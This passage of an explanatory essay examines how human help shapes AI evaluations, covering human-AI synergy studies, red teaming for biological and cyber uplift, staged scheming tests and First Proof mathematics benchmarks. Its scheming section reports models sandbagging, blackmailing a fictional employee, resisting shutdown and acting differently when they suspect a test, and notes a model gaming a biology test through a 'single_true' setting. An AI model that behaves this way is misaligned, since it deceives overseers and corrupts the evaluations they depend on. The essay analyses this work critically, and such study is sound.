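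They used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The data appear to come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a public collection built from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for AI models. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, chosen at random from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants, also chosen at random, first had to try the nine questions alone.

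*Want to get better at using AI?*, a paper from Northeastern University, found that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, after allowing for question difficulty and individual ability. Working alone, people got about 56% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. The two models' own scores differed by 32 points, but the gains they gave people differed by only 6. People with low solo ability gained most, although those with high ability still had the best scores. Some of that difference in gains is unavoidable, since someone who already gets 90% right can gain at most 10 points.

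Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in the meta-analysis's terms a gain over people alone is augmentation. Whether the pairs also beat the model depends on how well the researchers drew out the model's ability when they tested it alone. Chang and colleagues ran that test in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with a single letter, as it does on many leaderboards. In the other, it could answer freely, and a program picked out its choice. When GPT-4o answered freely, it did significantly better alone on the mathematics questions than people did with its help. Llama's users did no worse on those questions than Llama did alone when answering freely, which makes their gain look less like a joint achievement than the 39% suggests.

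The 71% and 39% are 32 points apart, but the gap between the models averaged 25 points when they answered freely, so the two figures may well come from the single-letter format. If so, the models were under-elicited, which made the users look more helpful than they were.

### Evidence that the two abilities differ

Riedl and Rosas tested whether κ, a person's ability when working with an AI model, adds information beyond θ, their ability alone. They used the expected log predictive density, which measures how much probability a fitted statistical model gives to answers that weren't used to fit it. Treating the two abilities as distinct improved this figure by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2.

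An improvement of five standard errors is strong evidence that the abilities aren't identical, but it doesn't show that they are far apart. If 667 people answered 12 questions each, the improvement of 50.9 is spread over about 8,000 answers and raises the probability of a typical answer by less than 1% of its value.

There is other evidence that κ measures a real skill. Users who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80 (0.53 to 0.96). Someone who just copied the AI's answers would gain only on the first kind. Letting a person's collaborative ability vary with question difficulty didn't improve the predictions, so one number per person seems to be enough for this set of questions.

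Riedl and Weidmann also found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows or believes, predicted people's success with AI but not their success when working alone. In Northeastern University's account, some participants opened with "Help me answer this question" and never gave the chatbot the question. Others told it that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation a twelve-year-old could follow, which plausibly gets better answers. The researchers didn't assign anybody a level of theory of mind, however, so a related trait, such as care or patience, could explain the result.

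### Two users of the same model

Suppose Ana and Ben each look for faults in a long series of programs, working alone on some and with the same AI model on others. The model also checks the programs alone. All the faults have difficulty 0.

| | Success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | α = 0.41 |
| Ana alone | 30% | θ = −0.85 |
| Ana with model | 75% | κ = 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69 |
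| Ben alone | 50% | θ = 0 |
| Ben with model | 50% | κ = 0 − 0.41 = −0.41 |

Ben is a better programmer than Ana, but she is better at using the model. Since α is the same for both, the 25-point difference between their assisted scores comes entirely from κ. Someone who saw only Ana's sessions would overrate the model, and someone who saw only Ben's would underrate it.

The estimates also give testable predictions. On harder faults, with difficulty 1, Ana with the model should succeed 52% of the time, Ben with the model 27%, and the model alone 36%. If a new model's ability is one unit higher, the corresponding rates on the original faults should be 89%, 73% and 80%. The first two rates assume that Ana's and Ben's skills carry over unchanged to the new model.

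The example works only with many programs per person. With only nine assisted tasks each, as in ChatBench, the 25-point difference would have a standard error of about 22 points, so Ana might have been lucky. With so few tasks, researchers can learn how skill varies across hundreds of people, but they can't say much about any one of them.

### What the estimates depend on

Nobody can separate α from κ without a model-alone condition, because adding 1 to α and subtracting 1 from everyone's κ gives exactly the same predictions for assisted work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating one AI system's profile, where data from a single system can't separate its capabilities from other parameters that trade off against them. Randomly assigning users to models partly helps. If two groups of users are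 alike on average, the difference between their assisted scores shows which model helped more, but not how well either model would do alone.

Each participant in ChatBench used only one of the two models. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that data from this design can't show whether a user is good with AI in general or just works well with that particular model. Researchers could find out by having the same people use several models. If a model changed halfway through the study, the change in α would look like a change in the users.

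Solo scores have to come from the same people who work with the model, and those scores may change over time. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measures people's ability at logic puzzles before and after a phase when they can use AI, and allows that ability to rise or fall. If working with the model teaches people something, their earlier solo scores understate their skill when they later use it.

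The tasks also need to be comparable, and assigning each question a single difficulty is only an approximation. Some questions are hard for people and easy for models, and others become hard only when a user describes them badly. Chang and colleagues tried to predict how often people with AI would get each question right from how often people alone and AI alone did. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

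Even a perfect estimate of κ doesn't show what kind of help the person gave. Ana might ask clear questions, supply hints, or recognise wrong answers. If she had read the answers beforehand, her κ would be very high, and the equations would not distinguish that from skill.

The estimates also can't show who deserves the credit for a particular success. Ana and the model together succeed 75% of the time, and the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. Per 100 attempts, the model alone would therefore have missed at least 15 of the 75 joint successes, or 20%. It would have missed at most 40 of them, or 53%, because it fails 40% of the time alone. The scores don't show whether a particular success was one of these. For a one-off research problem, even these bounds may be unavailable, because there may be no similar problems from which to estimate the two success rates.

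### When a joint gain is possible

A person and a model can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes and can tell whose answer to use. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into exact conditions for yes-or-no decisions. They record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right, which gives eight possible patterns. They apply the conditions to seven medical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and decided again. Two of the seven are shown below.

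| First diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 38 | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 45 | 202 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 16 | 11 |
| Right | Right | Right | 161 | 947 |

The final diagnoses beat the AI if they were right where the AI was wrong more often than the reverse. For the X-rays, they were right where the AI was wrong in 10 + 45 = 55 cases, and the reverse happened in 9 + 16 = 25, a gain of 30 cases in 288, or about 10 percentage points. Compared with the clinicians' first diagnoses, the counts are 48 and 21, a gain of about 9 points. Both gains are positive, so there was synergy.

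For the MRI scans, 77% of the final diagnoses were correct, which was 1 percentage point better than the radiologists' first diagnoses but 3 points worse than the AI's. The radiologist's first diagnosis and the AI's were both wrong in only 83 of the 1,548 cases, so a radiologist who kept the diagnosis when the two agreed and always chose the right one when they conflicted would have scored 95%.

The conditions become simpler if the final answer always matches the person's and the AI's when those two agree. The team then achieves synergy if and only if the person is right more than half the time when the final answer matches the person's but not the AI's, and the AI is right more than half the time when the final answer matches the AI's but not the person's. These conditions follow from arithmetic, so they can't predict whether a new team will succeed, but they are useful for finding where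 an existing team goes wrong.

In all seven sets, the clinicians' final diagnoses were more accurate than their first ones. The final diagnoses were also more accurate than the AI's in only the three sets where the clinicians had initially outperformed the AI, which is consistent with the meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues attribute the results in the other four to a "dominance trap", in which people rely on a strong AI so heavily that they stop correcting it.

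Their counts suggest nearly the opposite explanation, that clinicians trusted the AI too little. In the MRI data, the radiologists kept their own diagnosis in 440 of the 507 cases where the AI disagreed, and the AI was right in 238 of those 440. In the other three datasets without synergy, clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 68–74% of disagreements. More practice with feedback might have helped them.

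The method fits conversations with a chatbot less well, because the model's answer depends on what the user has told it. An evaluator would have to get the model-alone answer from a separate session that contained only the task. The table's second row would then be the most interesting. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, a case can fall in that row because the clinician changed an answer on a hunch. In an open-ended task such as the payroll fault, a case falls there when the person and the model each failed alone but found the cause together.

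## Red teaming by experts and staged scenarios

Uplift trials need many participants and months of work, so developers also use red teaming, in which a few testers pose as hostile users and try to get harmful output from a model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes testers who attack the company's safeguards "just like a determined and well-resourced adversary might".

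A red teamer stands in for a possible user, so the right amount of help is whatever that user could give the model.

| Whom the tester represents | Help the tester may give | What would spoil the result |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur | Plain questions, and anything a web search turns up | Knowing which of the model's answers to doubt |
| A lone specialist | Everything such a specialist knows | Advice from specialists in other fields |
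| A well-funded group | Several experts, a good scaffold and months of work | Too little time or money |
| Nobody, because the model acts alone | The opening instructions | Any comment during the run |

### When to give the model all the help available

A developer deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards wants to rule out danger, so it should use the strongest testers it can find. If specialists with good tools and plenty of time can't get a workable plan out of the model, amateurs almost certainly can't either.

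The bound from an expert panel applies only to people with less skill, time and money than the panel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its test results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. OpenAI allows for one source of under-elicitation, refusals, by counting them as correct answers. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether the model beat the experts depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

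The argument against maximum help is that a success may not show what the model contributed. If a specialist and a model produce a plan that graders consider feasible, the specialist might have written much the same plan alone. A developer that credits the model with the whole plan may restrict a model that added nothing. Every model may also get a similar rating because the specialists are good, which would make the ratings useless for comparing models.

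Maximum help therefore suits decisions in which a failure would be reassuring. It is much less suited to decisions that depend on how much the model added, such as whether to keep novices away from it or whether it is more dangerous than its predecessor. For those, the evaluator has to subtract what the tester already knew.

### Subtracting what the tester knew

One way to separate testers' knowledge from the model's is to have them write the best plan they can before using the model, noting how sure they are of each step. Graders can then compare this plan with the one written afterwards. The comparison still overstates the model's contribution, because people recognise more than they can recall. A specialist who left a step out of the first plan may recognise it among five that the model suggests, and that choice is the specialist's contribution.

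Testers can also mark each useful thing the model told them as already known, easy to look up, or new. These ratings take little effort to collect, but once people are told something, they readily believe they already knew it. Evaluators can check such claims against the plan from before the session.

Graders who don't know how a plan was written can't favour the model or mark it down. But blind grading doesn't remove the tester's knowledge from the plan, so it also needs comparison plans written without the model, as in the Amazon study of attack plans described earlier.

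Testers without domain knowledge can't pass it on to the model, but they may ask poor questions and so fail to draw out all the model can do. Anthropic addressed this in an exercise for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists.

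The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" on this task. It also reported that the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result is weak evidence because there were only five teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, the best generalist team would beat at least one specialist team on any given measure 90% of the time, and this could easily happen even if specialists were somewhat better.

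Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without it, but nobody tested this. The exercise therefore can't show how much of the generalists' performance came from the model, the people prompting it, or a doctorate in microbiology.

### Information gained by the person asking

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that has the subtraction built in. It compares how strongly the asker believes the right answer before and after an exchange with the model. If p₀ is the probability the asker gives the right answer beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards, the gain is

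p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

The logarithm is the theory section's measure of help, applied to belief instead of success. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by p₁ so that a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 no longer counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives examples in bits.

| Asker | Before | After | Logarithm alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then nearly sure | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
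| Ignorant before and after | 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 | 0.03 |
| Novice guessing among four options | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Expert who already thought so | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Expert whom the model misleads | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.17 | −0.32 |

The novice and the expert in the third and fourth rows end up equally sure of the answer, but the novice gained eleven times as much. An expert's own knowledge makes the finished plan look better and the measured gain look smaller. A specialist's report of learning nothing from a model is therefore poor evidence that a novice who could think of the same questions would learn nothing.

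Multiplying by p₁ also makes losses count for much less than gains. If a model takes one person from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 0.9 to 0.1, the average gain is about 1.3 bits, even though the two are no better informed on average. A safety team worried about the one person who learns something dangerous may accept this, but anyone who wants to know whether the model helps people overall should report the losses separately.

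In the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, the asker was a language model answering multiple-choice questions, so the researchers could read its belief from the probabilities it gave each option. Human testers would have to state their own probabilities, which they may do badly. An attack plan or a research project has no list of options, so an evaluator would have to break it into questions with known answers. The evaluator also needs a comparison group of askers who have only the web, as in an uplift trial.

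### What the 2026 system cards disclose

Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic takes precautions as though Mythos 5.1 can. A model meets the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon, which Anthropic concluded Mythos 5.1 can't do.

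Much of the evidence came from experts who developed attack scenarios with a version of the model that mostly doesn't refuse. They rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The chemists may have differed in what they already knew, how they prompted the model or what they asked it to do, but Anthropic doesn't give enough detail to tell.

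Anthropic describes the scenarios as "produced by the model, guided by expert red teamers". The experts who judged them largely feasible had guided the scenarios themselves. Anthropic also asked its own science fellows to attempt a design. The model contributed substantially, but the fellows had to "lean on their subject-matter expertise to frame queries" that would get useful information from it. The model's errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, and the errors were "carried forward by those who do not".

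This evidence is relevant to the higher threshold because a model that makes mistakes only an expert can catch doesn't replace the expert. Anthropic gives such mistakes as one of its reasons. The lower threshold depends mostly on how good the plans would have been if nobody had caught the errors, which this evidence doesn't show. Graders could measure that by scoring each plan twice, as the model first gave it and after the expert's corrections.

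The account of the human-run tests gives the 16 hours for the crop exercise but not the length of the expert sessions. It also omits the experts' messages, the number of errors they caught, and the plans they could have written alone. Publishing all of this in full could be dangerous, but Anthropic could publish the counts and times, or show an outside assessor a complete elicitation log.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. It mainly criticizes the conclusion for depending on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of this part of its risk assessment, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks.

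OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software by itself. OpenAI notes that in ordinary security research, a person points the agent at promising parts of the program, contributes ideas and keeps it out of dead ends. It barred all of this help from the test. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were "not allowed to give the model any expert knowledge or ideas".

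Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. Experts then determined that the test version lacked some of the protections in the released product, so OpenAI asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts had found an error in the test, not in the model's work, and the request provided little help beyond indicating that the first attack was worth building on. A repeat of the test could avoid even that hint by starting with the official release. In a separate test, Astra gained control of an operating system within 12 hours.

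This is far stronger evidence of what a model can do alone than a scenario developed with an expert. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the exact prompts or say how many runs, or attempts on other targets, failed. It withheld the product names and technical details because some of the flaws may remain unpatched. That is a good reason, but publishing the number of attempts would not have revealed any of those details.

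Help can also get into a test that no expert steers. In one of OpenAI's automated biology tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some development versions of the model worked out that only one did from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and retired the test partly because of it.

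### When the evaluator supplies the motive

Red teams also look for misbehaviour, such as lying to users or disabling oversight. These tests concern propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, as well as capability. Just as an elicitor can make a model look more capable by hinting at the answer to a payroll problem, they can make it look worse behaved than it is by supplying the goal, the opportunity or the idea of breaking a rule.

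In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues apply this objection to research on scheming, AI safety researchers' term for a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want it to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But researchers hadn't worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance, so the anecdote proved little. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced a longest "sentence" of 16 signs, in which he repeatedly asked for an orange.

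Summerfield and colleagues find that work on scheming relies on striking examples too, and that it lacks controls, has unclear theory and uses language that assumes models have intentions. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to hazardous questions, and it did. This shows that models follow instructions, which is less worrying than hiding their abilities unprompted. In another, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to put the model under strong pressure and close off other ways of reaching its goal.

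Their most useful suggestion is to replace the menacing story with a harmless one. A model told to recommend dessert A, and also told that dessert B is better, may waver between the two because what it was told conflicts. A model told to finish a task at all costs, and also to shut down, may waver for the same reason. If models waver at similar rates in both cases, the shutdown result is no evidence of a drive to survive. A model that sometimes ignores an instruction to shut down is a practical problem whatever the cause.

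Researchers who run such tests have accepted much of this, and agree that claims about propensity need controls because it is easy to get almost any behaviour from a model by asking for it. They defend staged scenarios for two other purposes. An elaborate enough deception is evidence of capability even without a control, since a model is unlikely to produce one by accident. And if a developer expects its model never to blackmail anyone, a single counterexample disproves that expectation, however contrived the scenario. They add that they presented the blackmail study openly as a stress test, and that words such as "wants" fairly describe the character a model is playing.

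Summerfield and colleagues consider a model that schemes only on request much less dangerous than one that does so unprompted, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Their reasoning holds for accidents, but compliance doesn't protect against a user who asks the model to scheme.

### Removing the nudge

*More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports how models behaved when Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, removed the "strong goal nudge" from its prompts. The nudge was a statement that nothing mattered except the goal in the prompt. Without it, the prompt gave only the goal. For one task, where a model could avoid losing an ability by deliberately doing badly, Apollo also tested a prompt with no goal.

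More capable models schemed more on average both with and without the nudge, so the nudge doesn't explain all of the behaviour, though results varied widely between tasks. Apollo also compared the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with an earlier version. With the strong nudge, the two schemed at about the same rate over seven tasks. Without it, the released version schemed about half as often as the earlier one. If Apollo had run only the nudged tests, it would have missed this improvement, presumably because the nudge overrode whatever Anthropic had changed.

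Apollo had meant the strong nudge to override a model's propensities so that its tests would measure only capability, but it now says they measure a mix of both. If one model schemes in 70% of nudged runs and another in 30%, the second may be just as able to scheme but less inclined to. Apollo regards only the version with no goal as a clean test of propensity. Even in that version, the researchers had built a situation that rewarded poor performance, so the result doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary use. *SchemeArena* (2026) is designed to test propensity and capability separately, examining when agents scheme voluntarily and how well they carry out a scheme once they have guidance.

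The nudge can also be in the instructions to a model that runs the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four, also ran the tests by playing the user and inventing the results of the tested model's actions. Its instructions for that role included a line telling it to try to find misalignment.

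Souly and colleagues noticed that this instruction sometimes led the evaluator model to make harmless tasks look suspicious. The evaluator model turned one task, about improving a model's mathematics, into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers therefore added a "No Pressure" condition without the instruction. They also removed descriptions of specific misbehaviour from the scenarios, so the comparison can't isolate the instruction's effect. Someone reading only the tested model's transcript would have seen an odd request and a refusal but not the instruction that led to them, so a log of such a test has to include the evaluator model's prompt.

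The evaluator model could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which is a form of selection. The more of these branches it tries, the more likely it is that at least one will show misbehaviour. Souly and colleagues therefore report the result on the last branch, on any branch, and averaged over all branches.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some cases, but all those that people checked were false alarms. Here the staging may have biased the result toward good behavior, because a model may behave better if it sees signs that it is being tested. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it,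 which their scenarios could have missed.

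## Records of human help in mathematics and science

Mathematicians often can't repeat a test with a different prompt, as a red team can, because once somebody has solved a research problem and posted the solution, any model with internet access can look it up. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) calls such problems "single use". When somebody announces that a model has solved one, readers have to rely on a record of what people did while the model was working.

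### First Proof, February 2026

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their research. The eleven mathematicians had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and released them about a week later. They wanted to know how well AI systems could do "without an expert in the loop". In their own trials, they gave each public model a single attempt and did not reply to its answer, although they expected that replying would have produced better answers.

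According to the project's website, a model should not rely on people for mathematical ideas or for help isolating the core of a problem. But participants ran the tests themselves, and the organisers didn't enforce any rules, asking only that participants "ideally" share complete transcripts.

OpenAI and Google both entered First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" of an unreleased model. Google used Aletheia, a scaffold in which one part writes a proof, another checks it and a third revises it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports no human intervention while Aletheia was producing its solutions.

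| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model, still in training at the time | Aletheia, run on two versions of Gemini |
| Suggestions | Sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked fruitful | None |
| Feedback | Asked for more detail on some proofs after experts had commented | None |
| Selection | Best of a few attempts on some problems, chosen by people | One preferred solution out of two |
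| Problems probably solved | 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |

OpenAI's suggestions may have contained only ideas the model had already written, but they were still task-specific hints, because a person chose which of those ideas deserved another try. Requests for more detail can help in a similar way, by showing the model which step looks weak. Google's team thought a proof might still count as autonomous after such a request if the full transcript showed no mathematical content from the human, but they noted that only an expert would know which step to ask about.

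According to the OpenAI researcher James Lee, the model could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start and at least three more as its training continued. The training and the human help may each account for some of the improvement, but OpenAI's description doesn't separate their effects.

Google's result also includes some human judgement. One version of Aletheia solved four problems and the other solved five, so choosing between them at random would have given 4.5 on average. The reported six comes from taking the better of the two solutions to each problem, and Feng and colleagues write that naming a preferred solution "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". They call selection by experts "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do. One of the six, problem 8, is also doubtful because only five of seven experts accepted the proof.

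On problem 10, two researchers sampled answers from Google's public Gemini 3 Deep Think and combined the best parts, work that a scaffold can also do. Their solution was as efficient as one Aletheia found by itself, and finding it took far less computing.

Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked about entries with human input, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Readers can largely answer this for Google's entry from the published prompts and outputs, but for OpenAI's they would need to see the suggestions and the attempts that people rejected.

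### Replacing the person with fixed prompts

OpenAI later added an appendix to its proofs, containing prompt patterns that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models". This is useful because a fixed prompt can't react to a particular proof. If a model does as well with fixed prompts as with an expert, it didn't need the expert's reactions.

However, OpenAI added the appendix after its staff had worked on the ten problems. A pattern such as "look for a gap in your argument and repair it" would be a general instruction, but one that named a promising method would still be a hint, even if a program delivered it. To measure how much the patterns help, an evaluator would have to freeze them, write a rule for choosing among attempts, and test both on problems that the prompt writers had never seen.

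Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 new problems with no follow-up, 18 with the fixed prompts and 20 with an expert. The fixed prompts then account for six of the eight extra solutions, and anybody who copies them can expect a similar gain. The other two might come from the expert's mathematical knowledge or from better-worded requests, so solving fewer problems with the fixed prompts doesn't prove that the expert supplied any mathematics. OpenAI's announcement gives no results of this kind.

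### The second and third batches

After February the organisers changed the test. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they had found it hard to tell how much of some solutions came from the AI and how much from mathematicians guiding it. They therefore ran the second batch themselves and turned down offers to test unreleased models.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the new procedure.

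1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Each also wrote a statement, before the testing, of what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find.
2. The contributors tried their problems on several public models. Two problems dropped out at this stage, and the models solved none of the ten in the final set.
3. The organisers ran four systems on machines they controlled: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from university teams. Each system got the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours, with no further interaction.
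4. Two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.
5. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports, code and logs.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

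People still helped in ways the rules allowed. The university teams built scaffolds, and the contributors supplied well-posed questions, some of which included the answer. One problem asked for a proof that a certain quantity was √3, so the systems didn't have to discover the number. The organisers consider finding good conjectures at least as important as proving them, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing how well systems find them.

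The third batch, in October 2026, again allowed no human input. First Proof (2026) announced that the ProofCouncil scaffold had solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other three scores: four for the MerLean scaffold, three for Anthropic's Siege, and none for Humanize, which used an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run).

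ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra and several other models, so its lead of two problems is a rough estimate of what a scaffold, additional models and more computing can add. It cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Astra solved its seven problems with one attempt per problem, a published prompt, and none of the follow-up that OpenAI's staff had given their model in February.

Siege submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. It ran on Claude Opus 5.5, although First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the more capable Claude Fable 5.1 among ProofCouncil's models. Siege's score is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic's best model could have done.

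### Why the batches cannot be compared directly

The organisers changed the test for each batch, so the best scores from the three batches (six, then seven, then nine) are not directly comparable.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Models | Any, including unreleased ones | Public only | Public only |
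| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative marks for wrong answers |

The organisers also screened the problems differently in February and June. In February they kept two that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved in their trials, while the June set contained none that the screening models could solve, so June would have been harder for similar models even without the ban on human help. In October, the negative marks gave systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure.

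ProofCouncil and OpenAI each solved two more problems in October than in June. With only ten problems, luck could explain a change of that size. A system with a constant 80% chance of solving each problem would solve seven or fewer about 32% of the time and nine or more about 38% of the time.

Comparisons within a batch are safer, because every system faced the same problems and the same grading. Even then, a combined score needs careful interpretation. For each of the ten October problems, at least one system could find a solution, but a mathematician with five conflicting proofs wouldn't have known which to believe without the referees.

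### Interaction cards and levels of autonomy

First Proof controls human help by banning it. Many mathematicians want to help the AI they use, so the alternative for their work is to record that help. Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose a human-AI interaction card, a short list of the prompts and responses behind a result, showing which came from a person and which from a model.

Google's card for First Proof has four entries and a link to the full text. A person pasted in the problems, Aletheia replied, a person supplied a fixed prompt for checking and formatting, and Gemini 3 Deep Think replied. The card makes it clear that nobody contributed an idea during the exchange. But it leaves out the choice between the two versions of Aletheia, which Google discloses elsewhere in its report. A card that records messages will tend to miss such choices, because a person can make them without sending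 a message.

A card that separates only human work from AI work can also hide which AI system corrected which. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript whose proof GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify, a separate AI checker, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. All of this was AI work, but GPT-6 Pro didn't find either error itself.

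Feng and colleagues also suggest a scale with two axes. One is the AI's share of the work, rated "primarily human", "human-AI collaboration" or "essentially autonomous". The other is mathematical significance, from level 0 (negligible novelty) to level 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Separating the two is sensible because a model can do trivial work entirely on its own.

The middle category covers different kinds of help. In one of Google's collaborations, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof. In other collaborations, a person supplies the plan and the model carries it out. Both kinds would get the same label, although an evaluator would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether the model can plan.

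Other scales use different criteria, so a level number means little without the name of the scale. At the top level of *AutoResearch AI* (2026), the AI controls the workflow, does the work and judges the result. At the top level of *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent works for hours or days, but a person still inspects its reports and corrects its course. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a mathematical physics project in which Gemini wrote the proof, Claude translated it into Lean (a language in which a computer can check every step), and a mathematician acted "as verifier rather than creator". That project would fall in the middle of the *AutoResearch AI* scale, at "human-verified, AI-executed".

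*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for claims about AI's mathematical ability, with blanks for the expense, the human supervision, the kind of task and the success rate. An autonomy level fills in only the supervision. The success rate can greatly change how impressive a result is. Google ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and experts were able to grade 200 of them. Thirteen correctly answered the intended question, and four of those were new. An interaction card for one of those four could truthfully show no human help, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the other 696 problems.

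In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was at most about 9%. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and readers can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

Some mathematicians want journals to adopt rules on AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that authors list what the tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, and that people get credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce. This requires a comparison with a model-alone condition. Like other such comparisons, it underestimates the model if the prompts are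 bad, and the referee then gives the human too much credit. Once the paper is online, the model may also reproduce the work by finding it.

A short declaration can avoid part of this problem by recording what the authors knew before they used AI. *Potential isotriviality of isocrystals and proper covers* (2026) declares that its authors proved a special case in July without AI, then asked ChatGPT for the general theorem in September and received a simpler proof that covered every case. Readers would still need the prompts to know how much of the earlier work the authors gave ChatGPT.

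### The Riemann hypothesis

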